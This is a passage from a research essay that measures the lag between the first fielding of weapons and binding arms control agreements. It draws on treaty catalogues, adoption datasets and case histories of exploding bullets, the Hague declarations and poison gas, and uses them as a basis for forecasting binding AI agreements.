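# How far arms control agreements lag behind the spread of weapons, and what the record implies for binding AI agreements

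## What the lag is and how to measure it

Arms control is an agreement between states to limit the weapons they make, hold or use. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to fire poisoned bullets at each other for the rest of their war. Governments have since signed agreements on gas, battleships, nuclear tests and landmines, but not on most weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews this history case by case and calls arms control the exception rather than the rule. Some agreements came before any army had the weapon, and others came after most armies had owned it for decades. The usual length of this delay matters now because governments are debating whether to bind themselves on artificial intelligence.

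### What states agree to, and when it binds them

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states that bans or limits the making, holding, spread, testing, deployment or use of a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth classify these agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation agreements apply earliest, by keeping the underlying technology away from states that lack it. Development and possession bans let a state have the technology but not the weapon. Limits on numbers allow the weapon but cap its quantity, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for warships. Deployment limits keep the weapon out of a particular place, such as the seabed. Rules on use let a state own the weapon and restrict only its use in war. *What Is Arms Control?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a coarser division into quantitative agreements (caps), qualitative agreements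 (bans) and horizontal agreements (limits on new possessors). It groups bans on use with bans on production, although the two have very different effects.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. States often restrain themselves without one. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 agree not to export certain missile technologies but have no legal duty to comply, and the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs without any explicit agreement.

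Governments first sign a treaty, which records that they accept the text. Each then ratifies it, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, typically a set number of ratifications. The Hague Declaration on expanding bullets is dated 29 July 1899 and entered into force on 4 September 1900 (Chas 2026, *Against the laws of humanity*). States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. They signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997.

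Some treaties are signed but never take effect. Five victors of the First World War signed a treaty outlawing poison gas in 1922, but France never ratified it, and it never entered into force. Even when a treaty does enter into force, many states can take much longer to join, and membership can differ between a convention and its protocols. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 127 parties, as of July 2024, to the 1980 convention on especially injurious conventional weapons, but 110 to the protocol on blinding lasers that states added in 1995.

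### The lag, and the number of possessors

The lag is the number of years from a weapon's first fielding or use in war, whichever came first, to the signature of the first binding agreement that limits it:

L = year of signature − year of first fielding or use in war

A negative L means that the agreement came before the weapon. Signature is a better end point than entry into force because it marks when governments settled their differences, whereas entry into force depends on parliaments and on whatever ratification threshold the negotiators chose. But a signature counts only if the treaty later took effect, so the gas treaty of 1922, which never did, has no lag.

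Signature and entry-into-force dates are easy to mix up. Scharre and Lamberth's summary table lists the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under 1970, when it entered into force, but the Biological Weapons Convention under 1972, when states signed it. Using the table's dates to measure the lag to signature makes the nuclear lag two years too long but doesn't affect the biological one.

Another difficulty is that the formula has no starting year when an agreement works so well that the weapon never appears. In 1967, states agreed not to station weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and no state is known to have done so since. L is negative in this case, but nobody can say by how much, so the entry should be "preventive, 1967" without a number.

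Years also say little about how many armies have a weapon. When states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, nuclear weapons were 23 years old and five states had them. Gas spread far faster. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Britain answered in kind within months, and by the end of the war the belligerents had developed 21 toxic agents and 66 million shells to carry them. A three-year-old weapon was in the hands of every major army in Europe. So each lag needs a companion figure, the number of possessors in the year of signature or, better, the adoption share:

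A = states that hold the weapon ÷ states able to hold it

The number of states that have a weapon is usually easier to find than the number that could build one. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is under 5 percent of the 193 members of the United Nations, but 30 percent of the 30 nuclear states at the upper end of what many people once predicted. Neither 193 nor 30 is a count of the states that could build a bomb. Where nobody has made that count, the number of possessors is safer to use than a percentage.

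The political scientist Neil Renic, in a seminar at Oxford University, sorted regulation into three classes by timing: before a weapon has been used in battle, while it is new and not yet widely used, and after wide and sustained use. The scheme is useful, but it combines age and spread in one scale, so it has no obvious place for weapons that are old but rare or new but widespread. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to cooperate. If they are right, the number of countries that have a weapon may predict an agreement better than the weapon's age does.

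### The coding rules

Every weapon gets two entries, one for the first binding limit and one for the strongest later ban, because one date is not enough for a case like gas. States banned gas-filled projectiles in 1899, fifteen years before French troops threw the first tear gas grenades of the First World War. They banned the use of gas in general in 1925. They did not ban making and holding it until 1993, which the Hoover Institution describes as a move from a formal rule to one backed by intrusive inspection. Counting from 1914, the lag is −15 years to the first limit and 79 years to the strongest ban, and an average of the two would be meaningless.

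Bans on use also need to be measured separately from bans on possession. The 1925 protocol did not change the adoption share. At the outbreak of the Second World War every major power had chemical weapons, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. The 1993 convention obliged its members to destroy their stocks, and by 2022 they had destroyed 99 percent of what they had declared. For nuclear weapons, the length of the lag depends on which stage is counted. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept them out of a continent where no country had placed any, the test ban of 1963 restricted explosions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted spread. Counting from 1945, the lag is 14, 18 or 23 years, so a figure is useful only if the stage is given with it.

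A signature alone doesn't show that an agreement worked, so two further entries cover whether the main possessors joined and whether the limit held. Scharre and Lamberth judge the latter by whether states in fact restrained their behaviour. The ban on gas projectiles has one of the earliest dates in the record, but it collapsed in the first war that tested it.

A weapon is fielded when it is issued to troops for service. An invention, a patent, a hunting cartridge or a test on a range does not count as fielding. Where historians disagree about the year, the row lists the alternatives alongside the preferred date. A weapon with no binding agreement stays in the data, and its lag is entered as the number of years since fielding.

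### One row in full: the exploding bullet

| Entry | Exploding bullet |
|---|---|
| First fielding | 1862, Union army (alternatives: 1857, 1863, 1867) |
| First binding limit | St Petersburg Declaration, 11 December 1868 |
| Entry into force | The same day |
| Lag | 6 years (1 to 11 on the alternative dates) |
| Possessors at signature | About seven; adoption share unknown |
| Stage | Use, in wars between parties |
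| Strongest later ban | None on possession |
| Main possessors joined | Yes, except the United States |
| Held | Largely, in spirit |

The starting date for the lag before the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration is doubtful. *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, gives the usual account. The Russian army invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hard surfaces and was meant for blowing up ammunition wagons, and in 1867 it produced a version that also exploded on soft surfaces, such as a human body. Counting from 1863 would make the lag five years, but that is the year of an invention, and other armies were ahead of Russia.

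*Gardiner's Explosive Musket Shell* (Hamilton, 2022) traces the idea to John Jacob, a British officer who had perfected an explosive rifle shell by the time of the Indian uprising of 1857, also for use against ammunition carts. In the American Civil War, the Union bought a time-fused version from the inventor Samuel Gardiner, over the repeated objections of its own chief of ordnance, who thought such bullets inhumane. The 11th Corps received nearly 10,000 in October 1862. About 35,000 reached troops in all, and the 2nd New Hampshire had some at Gettysburg in July 1863. The October 1862 issue is the earliest clearly documented one, so the lag is six years. It would be eleven years if Jacob's shells were accepted as fielded, or one year if only the Russian soft-target bullet counted. The French hunting bullet of 1857 mentioned in *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence* (Garibian,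 2022) does not count.

By 1868 Prussia, Austria, Switzerland, Bavaria and Britain had exploding bullets of their own. The Russian government did not want to use its bullet or let other states profit from having one, so it proposed a ban that May. Prussia asked for a wider rule on inhumane weapons. Britain, which relied on better machinery to make up for a small army, opposed any rule that might cover future inventions. The delegates settled on a narrow text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. The parties give up any projectile under 400 grams that is explosive or carries fulminating or inflammable substances. The ban applies only in wars among the parties and lapses as soon as a state outside the agreement joins either side.

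Britain signed only after securing that reciprocity, which left the powers free to fire exploding bullets at colonial opponents. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that states use such agreements to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over rivals, and finds that successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once. The Declaration looks like an early example, since it combined a humane preamble with careful bargaining over what each power would lose.

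The ICRC's *St. Petersburg Declaration* describes the Declaration as the first official renunciation of an inhumane weapon in history. The poisoned-bullet agreement of 1675 is almost two centuries older, but it had two parties and covered one war. The Declaration was the first such agreement that other states could join and that applied beyond a single war.

Whether the ban held is hard to code. France and Germany accused each other of using exploding bullets in the war of 1870–71, and the French worried, reasonably given the lapse clause, that the duchy of Baden had not ratified. One French surgeon found tiny lead fragments throughout a soldier's amputated thigh and concluded that an explosive bullet had caused the wound. Garibian shows that most doctors who looked into the charges were sceptical, since ordinary lead bullets also break up, though some allowed for isolated cases. In the First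 World War the Austro-Hungarian army issued an explosive "aiming bullet" whose flash helped gunners find their range. Cornish, a historian at the Imperial War Museums, finds the evidence that it was used on people in Serbia fairly convincing, but leaves open how common or official the practice was. Today armies routinely fire tracer rounds and small grenades that break the letter of the 400-gram rule, but they have not commonly used bullets designed to explode inside a body, which the rule was meant to prevent.

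### Base rates, reference classes and censored cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. If three of ten comparable weapons came under a binding limit within twenty years, the base rate is 30 percent, and a forecaster starts from that figure before adjusting for what is special about the new case. The cases treated as comparable are called the reference class, and choosing them can matter more than any later adjustment. Catalogues of arms control mostly list attempts. Scharre and Lamberth's runs from the poisoned arrows of ancient India to cluster munitions, and every weapon in it attracted at least an effort at restraint. Weapons that nobody tried to limit, such as the rifled musket, are missing. Such a catalogue can show how often attempts succeed, but it will overstate how often weapons get limited.

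Some weapons still have no agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations gives cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles as examples. We don't know how long their lags will be, but each is at least as long as the time since the weapon appeared. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, because the sample then includes only weapons on which states did agree.

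In a made-up example, states limited three of five weapons after 5, 10 and 20 years, while the other two still have no agreement after 8 and 60 years. The median of the three known lags is 10 years. To use all five weapons, we take those still under observation and without a limit just before each signing, calculate the fraction that remained without one afterward, and multiply the fractions together. At year 5, four of five remain (0.80). At year 10, two of three remain, because one weapon has been observed for only 8 years and is no longer counted, so the share is 0.80 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53. At year 20, one of two remains, which gives about 0.27. The share without a limit first falls below half at year 20, so the estimated median lag is 20 years, twice the median of the known lags alone.

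This procedure, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that weapons not yet limited resemble those that states have already limited. That assumption is doubtful. Scharre and Lamberth put military value first among the reasons states are unwilling to give up a weapon, so the unlimited weapons are probably the more useful ones, and even the corrected estimate of the lag may be too low.

These numbers give someone forecasting a binding AI agreement a starting point that does not depend on current diplomacy. The distribution of lags gives a first guess at the wait, and the possessor counts give some idea of how many governments had to agree. Choosing the right reference class is harder. Scharre and Lamberth regard AI as a general-purpose technology, think a ban on all its military uses is infeasible, and see more hope in limits on specific uses. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack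 targets without further human action, can reasonably be grouped with other weapons. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, fit that group much less well. Even the starting year for their lag is unclear, since a company may sell a model to the public long before any army builds it into a targeting system.

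## Catalogues of agreements and records of weapon adoption

Measuring how far agreements lag behind the spread of weapons requires a dated list of agreements and a record of which states had which weapon in which year. Peace researchers built the lists of agreements to study disarmament and inspection. The best record of adoption began as a project on how rulers use weapons against their own populations. The two kinds of record overlap much less than one would hope.

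### Lists of agreements

The largest catalogue belongs to the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. A working group released a first version in June 2024 and an enlarged one in June 2025, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Separate tables cover the agreements, the weapons and facilities they apply to, the inspection arrangements, and the links between agreements. The second version holds 128 agreements in six linked datasets, according to a study of ratification from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). That study identifies domestic politics as the main obstacle to keeping commitments, but the data do not record who within a country carries out the slow process of turning a treaty into law.

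The catalogue runs from 1817, when Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, to 2021. Each row is an agreement, so weapons that states never managed to limit do not appear.

Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. It includes failed proposals, so it can be used to calculate how often proposals succeed, but it starts too late to cover the earlier agreements on gas, bullets and battleships.

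Scharre and Lamberth's summary table goes back the furthest. Each of its 44 rows lists a weapon, a year, the rule's legal status, type and motive, and a judgment of whether it worked. The table doesn't record when armies first fielded each weapon or how many states had it, so a researcher would have to add both to calculate a lag.

Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception, yet 26 of the 44 rows count as successes of some kind, including a few that they qualify with "generally" or "largely". Six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, three had mixed or partial results, and three have unknown outcomes. Among rows with a known outcome, the success rate is 8 of 16 before 1945 and 18 of 25 after.

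I don't think forecasters should read much into those rates, because the rows are not independent. The Outer Space Treaty accounts for two of the successes, one for weapons of mass destruction in space and one for weapons on the moon, where nobody had any. The regional treaties on nuclear-free zones also appear in two rows.

The definitions set out earlier also exclude 13 of the table's rows. Six are religious laws, church decrees or the orders of a single ruler, such as the Tokugawa shogun's restrictions on guns in Japan. Seven more never bound anyone under international law: three cases of unspoken restraint, three sets of export guidelines, and a submarine ban that governments never ratified. That leaves 31 rows, some of which need checking. The table dates the treaty on conventional forces in Europe to 1991, but states signed it in 1990. It also lists the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban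 Treaty of 1996 as legally binding, though that treaty has never entered into force.

None of these lists records the circumstances in which governments signed. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis, relates treaties from 1816 to 1987 to military spending and serious international disputes. It separates treaties that limit arms from treaties that set humanitarian rules for fighting. Arms-limiting treaties came in periods of lower military spending. Spending tended to fall just before them but to rise before humanitarian treaties. Both kinds were followed by about three years of restrained spending, after which states resumed their military buildups. International relations were relatively calm before and after arms-limiting treaties.

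These are correlations, and the causation could run in either direction. Low spending may make a treaty easier to reach, or governments that expect a treaty may stop buying the weapon early. In both cases, the date of an agreement depends only partly on the weapon's age.

### The rise and fall of verified agreements

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre invited about 60 arms control professionals, students and young researchers to spend two days analysing its data for lessons about AI. According to the centre's *Events & Outreach* page, 19 teams took part. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts all 128 agreements by how compliance is checked. At the top level, inspectors have a right of access and can confirm what a state reports. One level down, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Below that, parties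 can only raise concerns with each other. The bottom level has no oversight and contains nearly 40 percent of the agreements, more than any other level.

The 40 percent figure is a share of agreements, although the headline above it uses the phrase "regulated weapons". It is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 gas protocol lack formal verification, yet Scharre and Lamberth code both as largely successful on the battlefield. An army's use of gas is fairly easy to detect, but its stockpiles are not, so a lack of inspectors matters much more for a ban on possession than for a ban on use.

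States concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that inspection requires states to trust each other while they are highly vulnerable to each other, and that this combination ended after the Cold War.

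That may be right, but one burst of agreements in the 1990s isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from others. Governments may have already dealt with the weapons they were willing to let inspectors see. Inspections can also continue without new agreements, as they do at chemical plants under the 1993 convention. Judging by the count, though, a forecaster who treats the 1990s as the normal pace for verified treaties will probably be too optimistic.

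Wan and colleagues misleadingly describe the top level as checking by an independent body. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* divides the same database into 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. International institutions run only 21 percent of them. In most of the rest, the parties inspect each other. Institutions do conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which are triggered by suspicion.

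How strict a treaty looks also depends on how its features are weighted. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored 31 agreements on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent the inspectors are and whether inspections start automatically. Its online tool lets users change the weight of each feature and see how the ranking changes.

### How weapons spread

The most useful source on weapon adoption is a dataset by two Copenhagen scholars, the political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender. They publish it through the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic collection of data on wars and states. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each state adopted each of 29 technologies between 1816 and 2023, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone.

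The data come from about 500 sources. Existing databases cover most weapons for the period after 1950. For earlier years, the sources include declassified intelligence reports on foreign armies, the sales registers of Colt and Krupp, and newspaper stories about arms deals. A state counts as having adopted a technology from the first year that its military or another branch of government has it in its arsenal. Prototypes and manufacturers' samples do not count, which fits the rule for first fielding used above. For 95.5 percent of the 5,320 state-technology pairs, the data give the exact year of adoption, or show that adoption came before the period covered or had not happened by its end.

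The data show only whether a state had a weapon, not how many it had. Hariri and Wingender argue that this limitation matters little, because armies prefer standard equipment and replace old models quickly. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had two million of them within five years.

The share of states that have a weapon, plotted over time, usually forms a stretched S. A few states adopt the weapon first, most others follow quickly once it has proved effective, and the rest adopt it late or never. The breech-loading rifle is the clearest example. Only Prussia and a few of its allies had it until the wars of 1864 and 1866 showed that it beat the muzzle-loader. By 1870 all but a few states had it. Tanks, jet fighters and modern artillery spread in the same pattern but did not reach every state within fifty years, probably because they cost much more than rifles.

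Hariri and Wingender plot the raw shares. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here t is the number of years since the first state adopted the weapon, K is the share of states that will ever have it, r sets the speed of adoption, and m is the year in which half of the eventual adopters have it. If, for example, K = 1, r = 0.2 and m = 20, about 12 percent of states have the weapon after ten years, 50 percent after twenty, 88 percent after thirty and 98 percent after forty. Delaying talks from year 10 to year 20 would leave negotiators facing about four times as many possessors, while a delay from year 30 to year 40 would add few. The harm done by a ten-year delay therefore depends on where it falls on the curve.

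The published curves show adopters as a share of all the states that existed throughout the fifty years, including those too poor or too small to get the weapon. The adoption share defined earlier leaves those states out, so it will usually be higher.

### What makes states adopt sooner

The lag to an agreement is easy to confuse with an adoption lag, which economists who study how technology spreads define as the time between a technology's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a particular state. In 1898, France adopted a field gun that absorbed its own recoil. Germany adopted one in 1904, so its adoption lag was six years.

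The average adoption lag for the leading states (Western Europe, Russia and the United States) is between five and ten years. Even these states lag on average because the lead changed hands, with Prussia and then Germany ahead for much of the nineteenth century and the United States for most of the twentieth. As a rough guide, the first government to field a major weapon has had less than a decade before its main rivals had it too.

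Hariri and Wingender then tested which circumstances went with faster adoption, using 1,064 pairs of state and technology. The figures below are years gained.

| Circumstance | On its own | With the other four | Also allowing for fixed differences between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's first adoption | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted it within those ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
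| Above-median material capabilities | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1, not significant |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3, not significant |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3, not significant | −0.2, not significant |

The last column in effect compares how soon the same state adopts different weapons, and only war and armed neighbours still matter in that comparison. Wealth and power no longer show a clear effect because countries' rankings on them change slowly, so the method cannot separate them from a country's other lasting traits. The tests leave out states that never adopted a weapon, and a shared arms supplier could make neighbours look as if they were reacting to each other. Fear is still a plausible motive, and governments have reason to be afraid, since states that started a war with superior arms won 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those that started one with inferior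 arms.

Taken together with the Rochester thesis, this finding is discouraging, because weapons spread fastest in wartime and next to armed rivals, while treaties that limit arms tend to come in calm years. The two studies use different samples and address different questions, but if both are right, a government that waits for calmer relations before it negotiates may have to reach agreement with many more states that already have the weapon.

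Hariri (2023) reports in *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* that arms also spread faster than civilian technology. Even when navies and merchant fleets used the same technology, navies adopted it sooner. The Royal Navy began sheathing its large warships in copper in 1779 and had covered the whole fleet by 1786, when only 3 percent of the merchant ships on the Lloyd's register had copper sheathing.

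### What the adoption data leave out

Hariri and Wingender were originally interested in internal repression, so they included only conventional weapons used for attack. They left out ships, which landlocked countries have no use for, and weapons that governments rarely use at home, such as ballistic missiles. Their advisers also suggested smokeless powder and new artillery shells, but correctly warned that data would be hard to find.

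The current version relaxes one of these rules. Correlates of War's *Arms Technology Data v1.1 available* announces the update, and *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) lists 31 technologies in eight categories, up from 29 in seven. The new category is ballistic missiles. This addition matters because ballistic missiles are among the few major weapons whose numbers the superpowers agreed to cap. About 30 states have them today, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.

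Separate datasets cover other weapons. For nuclear weapons, political scientists commonly start from the data that Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published in 2004, which distinguish between states that explored, pursued and acquired a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach list the countries that have had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, which is about as close as anyone has come to counting the states able to build a bomb. Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang cover chemical and biological weapons programmes, and Brian Crisher and Mark Souva cover warships from 1865 to 2011. *Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) tracks the land-attack cruise missiles that national militaries deploy.

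These sources vary in reliability. A state can keep a germ weapons programme secret for decades, far more easily than it could hide a battleship, so the possessor count for biological weapons is a count of known or suspected programmes. The arms transfers database of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, covers guided missiles and large guns in detail, but it records only transfers, so a state that builds its own weapons and sells none will not appear in it.

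### Joining the two sides

Matching the categories of the adoption data to the agreements between states gives this result:

| Category | Technologies | Limits agreed between states |
|---|---|---|
| Small arms | 7 | None on the rifles themselves |
| Machine guns | 2 | None |
| Artillery | 5 | Numbers capped in Europe, 1990 |
| Tanks | 5 | Numbers capped in Europe, 1990 |
| Fighter aircraft | 7 | Numbers capped in Europe, 1990 |
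| Combat helicopters | 2 | Numbers capped in Europe, 1990 |
| Armed drones | 1 | Non-binding export guidelines only |
| Ballistic missiles | Added in version 1.1 | Capped or banned between the United States and the Soviet Union |

No worldwide treaty has banned or capped any of the original 29. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets conditions on exporting most modern conventional weapons but does not limit how many governments make or keep. The one agreement that covered several categories, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, applied to a single region and later collapsed. The tank's lag is 74 years if counted from its first use in 1916 to that treaty.

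Counting the ban on German tanks that the victors of the First World War imposed in 1919 would cut the lag to three years. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) includes such imposed limits among arms control agreements, but warns that the gap in power between winner and loser may explain them better than any feature of the weapon. It is better to leave them out of forecasts, since they show how fast a victor can impose terms rather than how long governments take to agree.

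The match is even weaker when we start from the agreements and look for adoption data. Of the 31 binding rows in Scharre and Lamberth's table, only the one on conventional forces in Europe matches the 2025 adoption data. Two more, on intermediate-range missiles and on nuclear launchers, match if ballistic missiles are included. Two early rules on bombing from the air are doubtful matches because the data cover fighters but not bombers. At least 26 rows have no adoption record in the dataset.

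Hariri and Wingender's selection rules exclude nearly the same weapons that states have actually limited. They cover only conventional weapons, which removes nuclear, chemical and biological arms. They also cover only weapons of attack, which removes missile defences, and they leave out ships, which removes battleships and submarines. An improved weapon had to have proved its superiority through widespread use, so a weapon that states banned early enough to stop its spread could hardly qualify. And because the coding ignores technological regress, a state that gives up a weapon without replacing it still counts as having adopted it. The data are good for studying how useful weapons spread when nobody stops them, but they can't show a successful ban.

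No published study appears to have combined a catalogue of agreements with yearly adoption data to measure the lag between them. Vaynman and Volpe come closest. They list 24 military technologies, and their codebook includes questions about when each became available as an operational weapon and about any effort to limit it, including ideas that governments rejected before formal talks. They checked the list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they had missed no successful efforts. But they wanted to explain how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation, so they did not track how many states had each weapon from year to year. Their categories are also very broad. "Firearms", for example, covers several centuries of weapons, so no single starting year would suit them all.

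Vaynman and Volpe also exclude components, means of production and other technologies that cannot serve as weapons by themselves, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. They know of no international agreement to limit any technology of this kind. Including these technologies would have lengthened the list of those without a limit, but they think this would have been misleading because states had little to gain from restraint. That judgement may not apply to the chips that train frontier models. For the weapons that states did limit, the year each was first fielded and the number of possessors have to come from individual case histories.

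## Case histories: gas, bullets, battleships, lasers, mines and cluster bombs

Eleven cases cover most of the non-nuclear weapons that states have limited by treaty since 1899. In five, governments signed before any army had the weapon, or while only one had used it, so these agreements count as preventive. In the other six, governments signed after the weapon had spread. Germ weapons fit neither group well, because states banned their use in 1925, when hardly anyone had them, but did not ban possession until 1972.

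### Three declarations at The Hague

Delegates from more than 20 states met at The Hague in 1899 at Russia's invitation, and a second conference in 1907 drew more than 40 (Duerr, 2025). Russia's motives were partly financial, and the price of artillery largely determined the timing of the 1899 conference. Germany and Austria-Hungary had just bought quick-firing artillery, and Russia, which already spent about 4.4 percent of its net national product on its forces, could not easily afford to match them. According to Chas, the Russian war minister first considered a private deal with Austria-Hungary to postpone the expense. Approaching Vienna separately looked politically risky, so the government called a general conference. The 1899 delegates did not agree to limit armies or budgets, but on 29 July they signed three declarations on particular weapons.

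The first of these weapons was the expanding bullet, whose soft or hollow tip flattens inside the body and makes a larger wound. British soldiers complained that the narrow, fully jacketed bullet of their new rifle went through attackers on India's north-west frontier without stopping them. From about 1897 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made expanding bullets, and the army fired bullets of this type on the frontier and in Sudan. The lag is about two years, and few other armies had used such bullets in combat.

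The Tsar's programme for the conference did not mention expanding bullets. The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the subject after newspapers had described the wounds. *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth) attributes the ban largely to this press campaign. The jacketed bullets of the 1890s had a reputation as "humanitarian" because they left smaller, cleaner wounds, so critics could easily portray Britain's adoption of expanding bullets as a step backwards (Abbenhuis 2026, *Bullets That Do Not Kill*).

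The medical evidence against expanding bullets was poor. A German surgeon, Paul von Bruns, had fired them into animal carcasses and reported terrible damage, but critics pointed out that he had used soft-nosed Mauser bullets, not the British design. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston argued that singling out one bullet made little sense because every modern high-velocity bullet made dreadful wounds. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that his army needed the bullet against "savages" who kept charging after several hits. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban. Chas notes that it was a success for the other countries, which had to give up almost nothing.

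Britain, the main possessor, nevertheless went back to ordinary bullets in the Boer War. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*, it joined the ban on 30 August 1907, eight years after the others signed. The United States has never joined. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2011) reports wide adherence and several alleged violations, none of them known to have been proven. The ban succeeded even though the bullet is useful. Police forces and hunters prefer it because it stops a target faster and is less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, and Scharre and Lamberth note that American forces have also used it in hostage rescues.

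The declaration on balloons banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new analogous methods", which was broad enough to cover aeroplanes. The ban was limited to five years because the delegates expected someone to build a more accurate, steerable balloon soon. It expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Austria had floated unmanned balloon bombs over Venice in 1849, with little effect, so on a strict reading the lag is 50 years. Counting from the first bombs dropped from an aeroplane, by Italy in Libya in November 1911, the lag is −12 years, because the ban came first.

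When the powers discussed renewing the ban in 1907, several had changed sides. Britain had refused it in 1899 but now wanted it, fearing that aircraft would undercut its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy had advanced in aeronautics and expected to gain from bombing. These three, Japan and Russia stayed out of the new declaration, according to the note on lagen.nu, and of the great powers only Britain and the United States ratified it.

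Neither Hague declaration against bombing from balloons bound Germany when it bombed Liège from an airship in 1914, though Scharre and Lamberth write that it did so despite the prohibitions of 1899 and 1907. The first declaration had lapsed, and Germany had not joined the second. Germany had accepted only a separate 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns, and the meaning of "undefended" was open to dispute. The declarations did not bind Italy in 1911 either. A legal note of the time, *Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, repeated an unconfirmed report that an Italian bomb had killed four civilians in the town of Zanzour, and examined whether the declaration applied. The ban on bombing from the air is best coded as a limit that states let expire once they had aircraft worth using. Later attempts to restrict bombing produced no binding rules on air attacks against targets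 on land until 1977.

### Why the gas ban of 1899 failed

The third declaration banned gas shells, and its lag is −15 years. In the ICRC's text of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties give up projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Most delegates readily accepted this, since no army had such a shell and few officers expected to need one. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove an undeveloped weapon to be cruel.

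Missing members don't explain why the ban failed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows that it was in force for Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Austria-Hungary from 1900 and for Britain from 1907. The United States was the only great power outside it. Like the St Petersburg Declaration, the ban lapsed if an outsider joined a war between its members, but the United States didn't enter the war until two years after the first big gas attack.

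The declaration's wording is a more plausible explanation. It covered projectiles, so when German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand at Ypres in April 1915, their government could answer British and French protests by saying that they had fired nothing. The phrase "sole object" left a second gap, since a shell that scattered both gas and shrapnel arguably had two objects. Scharre and Lamberth find the German defence weak, because Germany had already fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. Neither attack had any effect. Within months of Ypres, both sides were firing gas from guns and mortars and had stopped pretending to comply. The loophole gave Germany an excuse for one method of attack, but it does not explain the tens of millions of gas shells that followed.

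Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on governments' ignorance of how well gas would work. The French tried tear gas grenades in August 1914 and found that the gas drifted away in the open air. Germany still feared that France was ahead, perhaps because American newspapers had wrongly reported a French gas shell. By the spring of 1915 every government wanted a way out of the trenches, and none knew whether gas would provide one. By 1939 they knew that it would not. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and it caused few deaths among troops with protective equipment. During the Second World War the main belligerents kept their gas in reserve, apart from Japan's limited use of it in China and a few isolated incidents in Poland.

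Armies had almost no gas in 1914 and restraint collapsed within a year, whereas in 1939 they had enormous stocks and restraint mostly held. This is the opposite of what Scharre and Lamberth suggest, which is that armies might have found restraint in war easier if they had not held the weapons at the outset. It is also evidence against the view that an early ban is always safer. One likely reason for the difference is fear of reprisal, because a government without gas cannot threaten to answer in kind. Another possible reason is that governments knew by 1939 that gas wins few battles, and two wars are not enough to separate the effects of the two. On either explanation, banning the weapon early did not help, and it meant that states made the promise before they knew what they might have to give up to keep it.

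### Hostile weather and blinding lasers

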